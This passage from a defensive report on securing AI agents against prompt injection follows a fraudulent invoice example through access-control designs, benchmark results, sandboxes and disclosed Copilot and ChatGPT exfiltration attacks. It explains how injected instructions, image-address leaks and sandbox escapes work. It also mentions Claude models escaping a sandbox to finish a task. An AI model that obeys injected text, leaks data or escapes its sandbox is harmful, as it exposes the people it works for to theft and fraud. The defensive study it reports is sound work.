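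The large differences between models are more trustworthy than the exact rates. Gray Swan and PromptArmor used different attacks and have different interests, but both found Google's Gemini 4 models near the top and Kimi K3.1 Pro far below them. A company can reasonably use these differences to choose a model, but it can't use a rate of 0.2% or 2.3% to estimate how many fraudulent payments to expect, because the tests didn't include its own tasks and attackers.

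The pump manufacturer could test a copy of its accounts assistant on 300 invoices containing different malicious instructions, some written as plain statements such as "our old account is closed", and count how many wrong account numbers end up in payment drafts. If none did, the true rate for attacks of that kind would probably be below 1%, provided the invoices were varied enough to count as separate trials. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, the standing instructions or the tools.

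## Access control: limiting what a misled agent can read and do

The pump manufacturer runs 300 test invoices to measure how often its accounts assistant obeys a malicious one. Access control limits the damage when the assistant obeys.

### Ordinary permissions

Companies already restrict what employees and programs can access, and the same measures work for agents. A company can give an agent its own account instead of letting it use an employee's. The logs then show which actions were the agent's, and the company can restrict or close the account without locking out an employee.

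Under **least privilege**, the agent's account has only the access its current task needs. To process invoices, the accounts assistant has to read the invoice mailbox, look up supplier records and draft payments. It doesn't need to open contracts or write to suppliers. If the software switches off those two tools for this task, the assistant can't send anyone the supply contract, however persuasive the seal invoice is. It can still put the fraudster's bank account number into a payment draft, because the task requires it to draft payments.

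Read-only access keeps an agent from altering records, but the agent can still leak data. When Aim Labs found the EchoLeak vulnerability, Copilot couldn't send email on its own, yet it still leaked data through the address of an image. Short-lived credentials are also only a partial defense. If the agent's login key expires after 15 minutes, a thief who copies it has little time to use it. But a fraudster who misleads the agent with an invoice doesn't need the key, because the agent is already logged in.

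Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. An ordinary program does a known job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can act as almost any program, depending on the request, and that the person making the request may know nothing about security. An agent therefore typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the task needs them.

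### When every permission check passes

Many agents run with the full permissions of the employee who started them, as ServiceNow's did by default. Suppose the accounts assistant works this way and follows the instructions in the seal invoice. It requests the supply contract from the document system, which checks the employee's login and returns the contract because this employee may read contracts. The assistant then uses the mail server to send the contract to an outside address, which the server allows because the employee may write to outside addresses.

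Both checks correctly established that the employee was permitted to take these actions, which is what they were designed to test. The employee never asked for either action, but the document system and the mail server cannot detect that. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the gap between authentication, which establishes who is acting, and authorisation of the particular action. The same gap let Tymshare's customer overwrite the billing file.

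Employees' permissions tend to be broad, which also makes them a poor fit for agents. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) explains that companies can give people broad access because they mostly act in good faith, fear the consequences if they don't, and work at a limited speed. An accounts clerk who wanted to copy every company contract might need weeks and would risk being caught and dismissed. A hijacked agent could do it in minutes, and the threat of dismissal wouldn't deter it.

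To stop the theft, the software has to check who is logged in and also whether the instruction to send the contract came from the employee or from the invoice.

### Planning before reading

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that the model can be misled. They say that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. One way to ensure this is to fix the agent's steps before it reads anything from outside.

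Their strictest design lets the model choose from a short list of prepared actions and never shows it the results. A shop's chatbot might send a link to the customer's last order or to the page for changing a password. Text in the shop's records can't mislead the model, because the model never sees it. But this design doesn't work for invoices, which the model has to read.

A fixed workflow can let a model read them safely if the software restricts what the model can answer. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model call with no tools reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is forwarded as an invoice, which its author could have achieved by sending a real one. The pump manufacturer could similarly have the model fill in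 a form with fields only for the order number, the amount and the due date, leaving no field for a request such as "send us the contract".

Agents can have somewhat more freedom if they plan first. The model reads only the employee's request and writes a list of tool calls, and the software blocks any call that isn't on the list. If the request is to send today's schedule to John Doe, the list has two entries: read today's calendar, and send an email to John Doe's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or another recipient, but it can change the email's contents. A plan also protects less when it is less specific. If it names only the tools for finding and moving files, not the files or the destination, injected text could still make the agent find sensitive files and copy them to a public drive.

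Weng and colleagues take this further for routine procedures such as a periodic financial report. A staff member approves the steps in advance with a cryptographic signature. The software then releases one step at a time and rejects any tool call that doesn't fit that step. This brought the attack success rate close to zero in their tests, but Weng and colleagues don't cover agents that have to explore freely.

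All of these designs make an agent less useful. For example, an agent that can query a database but can't see the results can't tell whether they answer the question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the steps. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, such as the amount on an invoice, the interpreter gives the document to a quarantined model that has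 no tools. The interpreter stores the answer under a name, which the privileged model can use in its program without seeing the answer.

Injected text can therefore reach only the quarantined model, where it can falsify the stored answer but can't add a step to the program. But a false answer may be all an attacker needs if it is an email address or an account number. So CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that uses these records to allow or deny the call. A policy for calendar invitations might allow one only if every invitee is trusted.

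### The label rules

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a related design from Microsoft called FIDES. **Information-flow control** means labelling data by origin and permitted readers, and checking the labels before each action. FIDES gives each piece of data a trust level, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a list of permitted readers. When the agent combines data, two rules determine the label of the result:

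- The result has the lowest trust level of anything that went into it.
- Its permitted readers are the people who may read everything that went into it.

If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, the second rule is

R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are allowed to read one report, and Ben, Carla and Dev are allowed to read another. Only Ben and Carla are then allowed to read a summary of both.

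The software makes two checks before a tool call:

- A message may go out only if every recipient is a permitted reader of what it contains.
- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if untrusted data did not choose it.

The rules don't depend on the model noticing an attack. Applied naively, though, they would severely limit the agent. Anything in a model's prompt could influence everything it writes, so after one outside email, all its later decisions would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's prompt, much as CaMeL does. If the agent needs to know something about an email before it can continue, a quarantined model can answer yes or no. The answer may be wrong, but it is too short to contain an instruction, so a company may decide to let the agent act on it.

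This is a more fine-grained version of David C's rule of thumb about dropping a model's privileges. Privileges drop separately for each value and each action, so one email from a stranger doesn't have to disable the whole assistant.

### The seal invoice under these rules

Suppose the pump manufacturer labels its data like this:

| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted | Accounts staff |
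| Supply contract | Trusted | Accounts and purchasing staff |
| Supplier record | Trusted | Accounts and purchasing staff |
| Seal invoice | Untrusted | Accounts staff and the supplier |

If the main model never sees the invoice's text, that text can't lead it to send the contract. If it does see the text and drafts the email, the draft combines the contract with the invoice, so only accounts staff may read it. The software blocks the message because the address in the invoice belongs to someone else. It would also block a message to the supplier's genuine address, because the supplier isn't among the contract's permitted readers.

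The company might reasonably add the supplier to that list, since the supplier signed the contract. The check on readers would then let the contract go to the supplier's mailbox, even if a fraudster had taken over the mailbox. If the company counts sending a contract as a consequential action, the other check would still stop the message, because the agent decided to send it based on the invoice.

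The false account number is harder to catch because it is part of a payment the company wants to make. The employee asked the assistant to process invoices, so the decision to pay came from a trusted request. If the software checks only the source of that decision, the payment draft goes through with the fraudster's number in it.

A stricter policy could require every value in the payment to be trusted. That would stop the fraud, but it would also block every honest payment whose amount comes from an invoice. Costa and colleagues allow different requirements for different values. In their example, a message's recipient has to be trusted, while its text may come from a web search. The manufacturer could likewise accept the amount from the invoice, up to the value of the order, and take the account number only from the supplier record, following Zhang and colleagues' suggestion.

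This works only if the invoice can't change the supplier record. If the assistant is also allowed to update supplier records, it could copy the new account number from the invoice into the record and then read it back as trusted. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a similar design. To rule this problem out, it requires any value that a tool writes into a trusted record to pass a check at least as strict as the check on any later use of that value. For the manufacturer, this means someone has to confirm a supplier's new bank details by another route before they go into the record.

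The labels also do little about misleading text. If a supplier's quotation leads the assistant to rank that supplier first, there may be no tool call to check. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person without breaking any rule.

### Progent: rules for each tool

CaMeL and FIDES track data through the whole agent, so a company usually has to rebuild its agent around them. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sits between an existing agent and its tools. Each Progent rule specifies a tool and the values it may receive, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

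A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An attacker could manipulate the model into proposing looser rules, so Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions, to check whether a change would allow any call that the old rules did not. A change that allows no new calls takes effect at once. Otherwise, someone has to approve it, unless the company has set the software to approve or refuse all such changes automatically.

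In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list from Alice, which includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs new permissions to read emails and post to Slack, so someone must approve them. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow messages only to that name. One of the emails then tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Even if the rule-writing model writes a rule allowing this, the solver detects the new permission and the approver can refuse it.

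Narisetty and colleagues note that Progent checks what a value is but doesn't track where it came from. A rule that the account number must match the supplier record would stop payment of the false invoice. But if the model that writes the rules took the account number from the invoice, the rule would allow the payment.

### Results on AgentDojo

In 2024 and 2025, researchers tested most of these designs on AgentDojo. This benchmark has 97 tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and Slack) and 629 attack cases, each pairing a task with an attacker's goal.

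CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. Companies pay for the text that goes into and out of the models, and CaMeL used nearly three times as much of it, according to Narisetty and colleagues' comparison.

Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of completed tasks. Shi and colleagues got this result even with the software approving every change to the rules, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed approval.

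Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent and none with the label checks on. However, when there were no attacks, the checks cut the share of tasks completed from 84% to 42%, averaged over the four settings. FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the main model, raised this to 50%. These figures are for GPT-4o. A stronger reasoning model, o1, used the hidden values better and increased FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

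The zero comes from a test in which the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company can't do this, because it doesn't know where the next attack will come from. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often a company would get them right. Narisetty and colleagues warn that in the deployed form of FIDES, data that nobody labelled counts as trusted.

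The basic agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, which matter most for the accounts assistant, while FIDES with its checks completed 52.5%. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues regard these failures as intended, since the rules are meant to prevent instructions in a file from causing the agent to change a payment.

Some information can escape even when the checks work. FIDES controls what a message contains, but not what people can infer from the agent sending it. If the accounts assistant writes to a supplier only when a rival has offered a lower price, the supplier learns something about the rival's price just by getting the email. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks of this kind in their own system.

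### Tasks that change along the way

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo made planning in advance look too easy. An agent asked to pay a bill can plan from the start to read the bill and send the money. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Outside text in AgentDojo also rarely contains instructions that the agent should follow, so a defense can do well by ignoring all instructions in that text. In real work, a checkout page may show "please log in first", and an agent that ignores this can't finish the purchase.

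AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, with 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. No attacks succeeded either, but that would also be true of an agent that did nothing. With Progent, fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded, but agents completed between 3% and 25% of tasks, compared with 10% to 60% without a defense. The model that writes Progent's rules made more mistakes when there were more tools to choose from, and by the later steps the rules blocked almost every useful tool.

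This test disadvantages fixed plans about as much as AgentDojo favored them. The agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so the researchers told them to finish without asking. A company could let them ask. Most of the manufacturer's invoices also follow a predictable course, so a fixed plan might handle those well and leave partial deliveries and disputed amounts to an employee.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects CaMeL to lose fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 in FIDES's tests partly supports this. But even a perfect planner can't plan for a fact that appears only in an email it hasn't read. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) conclude that agents with changing tasks must be able to revise both their plans and their rules. They also think a model will have to make some of the security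 decisions, but they would show it only short, structured descriptions of a proposed change, never the raw text that an attacker may have written.

### Attackers who know the defense

AgentDojo's attacks were written before the defenses, so its results don't show how well a defense works against an attacker who has studied it. The 12 defenses that adaptive attackers broke had also done well in tests with fixed attacks.

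Narisetty and colleagues tried such an attack on Progent, using a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% of the time with it. The researchers then disguised the malicious action as a harmless step that someone had already authorised, hoping that the rule-writing model would permit it. These attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that the politer wording made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the lower rate may be due as much to a weaker attack as to Progent. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer of its tasks under attack, 27.1% instead of 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

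Ma and colleagues used a stronger attacker, a program that rewrote each injection over six rounds and kept the version that worked best against the defense. On AgentDyn, it succeeded against Progent more than 12% of the time with two of the models they tested. They also tested DRIFT, which has a model judge whether a departure from the plan is acceptable. Rewriting the injections raised attack success against DRIFT from 2.6% to 5.4% when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but from 7.1% to 28.5% when it used Qwen3-235B.

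These results fit a weakness that Xiang and colleagues see in Progent, which gives untrusted text to the model that updates its rules. An attacker can use that text to manipulate the model into changing the rules, even though the software that enforces them is deterministic and can't be manipulated this way.

### ROPE: checking where each value came from

Ma and colleagues designed ROPE to avoid both fixed plans and models that judge untrusted text. The company first lists the values through which each tool could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. For each task, a model that sees the user's request but no outside content decides where each of these values may come from. It can accept the request, a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, or the user's protected records. The agent may then read anything and take its steps in any order. Before a tool changes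 or sends anything, ordinary software checks that each listed value appears, complete and unaltered, in an accepted source.

On AgentDyn, attacks against agents using ROPE succeeded 0.2 to 0.3% of the time across four models, and rewriting the injections made almost no difference. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks without a defense, 36.7% with ROPE, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. Several of ROPE's designers also worked on AgentDyn and knew its difficulties well, so an independent test would be useful.

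One of ROPE's failures closely resembles the accounts assistant's work. A user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The software refused the payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have written. It can't distinguish a real number from a false one, so it would have refused a false one too. For a household, the agent has failed to do the task, but for a manufacturer that keeps supplier records, refusal is the right result, and only the first invoice from a new supplier needs extra work.

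The choice of accepted sources still matters. If the manufacturer accepted account numbers from any authenticated email sent by a supplier the employee had named, a fraudster who controlled that supplier's mailbox could send a false account number that would be accepted.

Ma and colleagues also examined all 51 ordinary attacks that succeeded against ROPE on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In another 21, it was in content sent to a permitted destination, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague. In the remaining seven, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to a source that the attacker could write to. So 44 of the 51 attacks used free text, which has no correct source to compare it with.

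### RATION: limits on the whole task

Every check described so far looks at one action at a time. Du and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, point out that actions that are harmless individually can cause harm together. An agent with permission to restart a service could restart it so often that nobody can use it. Their design, RATION, therefore also keeps running totals.

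Some of its limits come from the user's request, such as a named recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or no more than three emails. The software blocks any call that would break them. Other limits come from records of similar tasks and cover which tools the agent may use, how many calls it makes, how many of those calls change something, and how much text it processes. The limits on quantities are normally set so that 95% of past runs would have stayed within them. If the agent is about to exceed one, the software holds the call and tells the agent to reconsider. It then raises the limit by half so that a long but legitimate task can continue.

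Du and colleagues compared RATION with other defenses on several benchmarks, including DTap, which covers 14 fields of work and uses attacks devised by an AI agent. The first figure in each cell is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the second is the attack success rate.

| Defense | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | DTap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% / 62.5% | 68.3% / 53.7% | 80.7% / 38.7% |
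| CaMeL | 42.5% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 68.7% / 28.4% |
| Progent | 80.9% / 7.1% | 6.7% / 2.2% | 77.1% / 31.1% |
| RATION | 83.6% / 0.0% | 63.3% / 1.4% | 80.4% / 16.5% |

On AgentDyn, CaMeL and Progent stopped nearly all attacks but also blocked most legitimate tasks. On DTap, they allowed most legitimate tasks and most attacks. The attacks probably succeeded because DTap has more than 50 simulated environments, and a general policy doesn't cover every harmful action possible in them. CaMeL completed 42.5% of tasks on AgentDojo, far below the 77% that its developers reported with a different model, so a company can't assume that it will get the published results.

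RATION has the best balance in this table, but its designers ran the comparison. They also set its limits from earlier runs of other tasks in the same benchmarks, so the limits closely matched normal behaviour. They would match less closely at a company with unusual or changing tasks. When attackers optimised their text against RATION in DTap's telecommunications tasks, their success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks altered the tool descriptions, and RATION's design relied on these being trustworthy. After the researchers added a safeguard that restored the original descriptions, the success rate fell to about 1%.

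Running totals are little help with the seal invoice. Paying the fraudster takes the same number of steps as paying the supplier, and unless the employee's request includes the right account number, the payment breaks no limit. RATION would be more useful if the invoice contained instructions to open every contract in the archive.

### Who writes the rules

A deterministic control enforces its policy exactly, including any mistakes in it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are hard to write by hand. If the policy for the accounts assistant covers payments but omits the tool that edits supplier records, the guarantee for payments may be worthless.

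Models can help write the rules, but their quality matters. For ROPE, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the list of sensitive values and their default rules, and the researchers reviewed it. The same model served as the router and loosened only two of the default rules over AgentDyn's 60 tasks. When Gemini 3 Flash was the router, it loosened 67, and the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. When the researchers stopped the routers from loosening any rules, no attacks succeeded, but agents with the cheaper routers completed only 15 to 18% of their tasks.

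Rules that block too much also create pressure to weaken them. When a rule stops an employee from paying a genuine invoice, the employee will ask for an exception, and each exception gives fraudsters one more thing to look for. The pressure is lower when the agent has a narrow job. The accounts assistant needs three tools to process invoices, and someone who knows the department could write down in an afternoon where each value in a payment may come from. AgentDyn's tasks give the agent 33 tools on average, and a general office assistant may well have more. Few companies could say in advance which values are dangerous for each of those tools and who is entitled to supply them.

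## Isolation: sandboxes, blocked exits and how they have failed

A company that can't list the dangerous values for 33 tools can still limit where an agent's code runs and which outside computers it can contact. These limits apply whatever the agent tries to do, so the company doesn't have to foresee each attack.

### What a sandbox limits

Many office assistants write and run short programs, for example to build a spreadsheet or convert a file. Injected text can make an assistant write a harmful program, so developers run this code in a **sandbox**, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. **Egress control** limits which outside addresses a system may contact.

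Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code, a coding agent that works on a developer's own computer, restricts both file changes and internet access. The operating system lets the agent's programs, and any programs they start, change files only in approved folders. Programs can reach the internet only through a proxy, which is software outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list and asks the developer about new ones.

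A sandbox has to limit both network access and file access. If a program could contact any address, it could send out every file it can read, including login keys. If it could change any file, it could probably break out of the sandbox and bypass the network limit.

Some secrets never enter the sandbox. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, a program saving its work to GitHub presents a restricted pass to a proxy. The proxy checks that the program is changing only the part of the project it is allowed to, then adds the real login. A hijacked program may be able to misuse the pass, but it can't steal the login.

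How strict the boundary should be depends partly on who uses the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that developers can usually judge whether a command is safe, so Claude Code can ask them for exceptions. Most users of Claude Cowork, which does general office work, can't judge that. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that can open only the folder the user has chosen.

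In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent a colleague a phishing email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one step was to send the colleague's cloud login details to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. As in SearchLeak, the model received the instructions as if they were the employee's own. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing connections work in such a case.

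The limits also have to be in place early enough. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the developer had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, the code was in the settings of a project that the developer had downloaded to review. A sandbox also has to hold even when there is no attacker, because Anthropic has seen Claude models escape from one just to finish a task.

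A sandbox around code does not restrict the agent's other tools, though. The pump manufacturer's accounts assistant uses tools connected to the company's real systems, because a payment draft that never left a sandbox would be useless. If the seal invoice misleads the assistant, the assistant can follow the invoice's instructions without running any code. The same applies to Cowork once a user connects it to a mailbox.

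### The exits of an office assistant

Email is the obvious way for data to leave, but the address in a web request can carry data too. An agent that opens web pages can send data out while appearing only to read. Links and images in the agent's answer can also send data out through the employee's browser.

A saved file can also contain an outside address, which other software may contact later when it scans the file or prepares a preview. Any approved service that stores, forwards or fetches content can also pass data to someone else. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both got data out through addresses the software allowed.

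A developer might try to close the web exit by forbidding the agent to make up addresses, so that it could open only addresses that already exist. The Hacker News describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that got around the need for new addresses. The attacker supplied a fixed set, with one address for each letter and digit and another for spaces, and ChatGPT leaked the data one character at a time. With 26 letters, ten digits and a space, there are 37 addresses, and each request carries

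log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits

of information. A six-digit login code takes six requests, but a contract of 20,000 characters takes 20,000. Slowing the leak down this much protects long documents fairly well and short secrets hardly at all.

The company's firewall is unlikely to catch these leaks. It allows or blocks traffic mainly by destination, and a company that uses Microsoft 365 has to let its computers contact Microsoft. The connection is normally encrypted, and even if software decrypted it, the request would look like an ordinary one for an image. If a Microsoft service then contacts the attacker's server, that request starts in Microsoft's network, where the company has no firewall.

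Anthropic had the same problem with its own service. Cowork's egress control let the agent contact Anthropic's servers, since the product can't work without them. An outsider reported that instructions in a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on its allowlist. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had worked perfectly and the data was exfiltrated anyway.

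Anthropic now thinks of each approved address as a "capability grant". Approving an address allows everything that anyone can do there, which in this case included uploading files to a stranger's account. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which lets a request through only if it carries that session's own credential. It couldn't make this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer.

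### Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI took a blunter approach with Lockdown Mode, a setting that lets customers switch off many of ChatGPT's exits. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends it for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most people don't need it. OpenAI first offered the setting to larger organisations and began extending it to personal and small-business accounts in June.

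Lockdown Mode is a deterministic control, so a disabled feature stays off even if someone persuades the model to try to use it. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what the mode changes.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only saved copies of pages | Current prices, news and stock levels |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web | Pictures and diagrams from websites |
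| Deep research | Off | Long reports that draw on many websites |
| Agent mode | Off | Tasks in which ChatGPT operates websites |
| Code written in Canvas, an editing workspace | Users cannot give it network access | Programs that need live data |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off | Users have to upload the files themselves |

Lockdown Mode closes the browsing exit instead of filtering it. Normally, ChatGPT requests a page from the site's server. In Lockdown Mode, it looks for the page among copies that OpenAI has saved, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. If injected text makes ChatGPT ask for an address containing a contract price, the lookup fails and the attacker's server receives nothing. A set of prepared addresses like ZombieAgent's would also fail, because browsing no longer reaches the attacker's server.

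OpenAI says that even in Lockdown Mode, injected instructions in a saved web page or an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour and make its answers wrong. If an employee uploads the seal invoice and asks where to send the money, Lockdown Mode does nothing to stop ChatGPT from giving the fraudster's account number.

Connected apps can also leave exits open. On personal and small-business accounts, the mode blocks live connections to outside services and any changes in apps that conflict with its protections. On the managed accounts that larger companies use, it doesn't automatically switch off every app, and administrators decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to allow any action in an app they don't trust. Even in a trusted app, it advises against actions that write or change something if an attacker might see the result. It considers reading from a trusted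 app less risky, but warns that this can supply the data an attacker wants to steal.

Under that advice, the pump manufacturer's assistant could, with some caution, read the mailbox and supplier records. It could also draft payments, because only employees see the drafts. It shouldn't write to suppliers, because an attacker may have taken over a supplier's mailbox. The supply contract would be much safer, but the assistant could still prepare a payment to the fraudster.

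On personal and small-business accounts, users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and will be tempted to when a saved page is out of date. Injected text could also make ChatGPT recommend this. On managed accounts, an administrator assigns the role that carries the restrictions, so employees are less able to remove them. Lockdown Mode does not change the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

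The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* says the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful, but that this is worthwhile for anyone who handles sensitive data. That seems right for someone who mainly summarises confidential documents, but a buyer who compares current prices for seals would lose the main reason for using the tool. OpenAI says the mode doesn't guarantee that data can't leave, since apps, unexpected combinations of features and new techniques may still let it out.

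### ReLeak: three more exits from Copilot

Microsoft had already restricted Copilot's exits when the team that found EchoLeak looked at it again. The team now works as Cato AI Labs, after the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in 2025. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three zero-click attacks the lab had found on Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts.

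As in EchoLeak, each attack started with an email that steered Copilot when an employee made an ordinary request. Microsoft's protection against injected instructions didn't prevent the attacks. According to TechRadar, Copilot refused a direct command but obeyed when the email presented the same action as a business requirement.

In one attack, the data left in the address of an image that Bing fetched. Bing had been the exit in SearchLeak too.

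In another attack, Copilot created and saved a document containing an outside address with the stolen data in it, and Microsoft's background software contacted that address while processing the file. The researchers got this to work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the data could leave after the chat had ended, so an employee who noticed something odd and closed Copilot might not have stopped the leak.

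The remaining attack used the sandbox in which Copilot runs code. Microsoft's documentation said this sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but the researchers found a way to send data from it directly to an outside server. A company that relied on the documentation for its risk assessment would have recorded this exit as blocked.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft patched the sandbox on 17 September, the processing of saved files on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. Cato knew of no customers who had lost data. Each route worked independently, so patching the sandbox in September left attackers two other routes for almost two months. The researchers didn't demonstrate all three in one attack.

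Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI agents, so it has a reason to judge harshly, and its own account of Copilot refusing direct commands suggests some progress. But the image route supports the criticism, because Microsoft had known since early 2025 that one of its trusted services could pass data on through an image, and a different trusted service could still do so in the summer of 2026.

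### ChatMate: the server under the sandbox

Rubrik, a data security company, found a different kind of failure in Copilot. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) describes the attack, called ChatMate, in which an employee uploads a Word document containing hidden instructions. These make the assistant run the attacker's code in its sandbox. The sandbox had no internet connection, but a flaw in the surrounding cloud software let the code escape to the underlying server, which was connected, and contact the attacker.

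The researchers could then send new requests to the employee's assistant, which had the employee's access to company data, and read the replies. The employee saw only a harmless answer about the uploaded document. A ban on customer-facing AI is largely meant to stop outsiders from conversing with a company's assistant, but ChatMate made this possible with an assistant that only employees could open.

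Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in April and paid a reward of $48,000, according to a Japanese press report, HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*. Customers didn't have to do anything. Ori Lahav, one of the researchers, said the sandbox had exposed more to attack than it needed to.

Rubrik's descriptions of the damage are harder to assess. Joe Hladik, who leads its research team, said in an interview that the attack gave "basically free access" to files, but SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026) reports that it potentially exposed files in the customer's own part of Microsoft's cloud. Rubrik sponsored the interview and launched products for governing AI agents at the same conference. Fiehler doesn't report access to other customers' data, although the assistant's code runs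 on shared cloud infrastructure.

### Central repairs and the attacker's cost

Customers of a cloud assistant depend on layers they can't inspect. The manufacturer could read Microsoft's description of the code sandbox, but it couldn't examine the server underneath or test what every approved Microsoft service does with an address. A flaw in those layers also affects many companies at once. An attacker who found the saved-file route could have used it against any company whose Copilot worked the same way.

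Microsoft could also fix these flaws for everyone, as it did with EchoLeak. A small manufacturer without security staff is probably safer using Microsoft's sandbox than building its own, even after ChatMate.

Central repair isn't always quick, though. Microsoft took about two months to fix ChatMate. Counting from when Cato reported them, the sandbox flaw in ReLeak took four to seven weeks to fix, and the image flaw took 12 to 16 weeks. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, a Copilot flaw that Varonis reported in December 2025 and Microsoft fixed in August 2026. Customers are exposed without knowing it until the repair, and they may learn little afterwards. When Cato published ReLeak, the public catalogue of software flaws had details for the code sandbox flaw, but the other two entries were still empty.

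Closing exits also makes attacks harder. ChatMate required several flaws in a row, including one in cloud software that had nothing to do with AI, and ReLeak took a specialist team. Few people who send fake invoices could do this. But an attacker has to find an exit only once per product and can then use it against every company that uses the product. AI agents that write and test prompts, as Cato's did, will probably reduce the work further.

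The number of exits also matters. Suppose an assistant can contact 20 approved services, and each has a 98% chance of offering no way to pass data on. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 20 are safe is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Reducing the list to five raises it to about 90%. The percentages are invented, but the example suggests that a company gains more from removing services it doesn't need than from inspecting a long list slightly more carefully.

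Making exits harder to use may also push attackers towards harms that need no exit, such as the false account number in the seal invoice. Closing exits is therefore worthwhile for a company with valuable secrets, but much less useful for one that mainly fears fraudulent payments.

### What isolation costs, and which harms it limits

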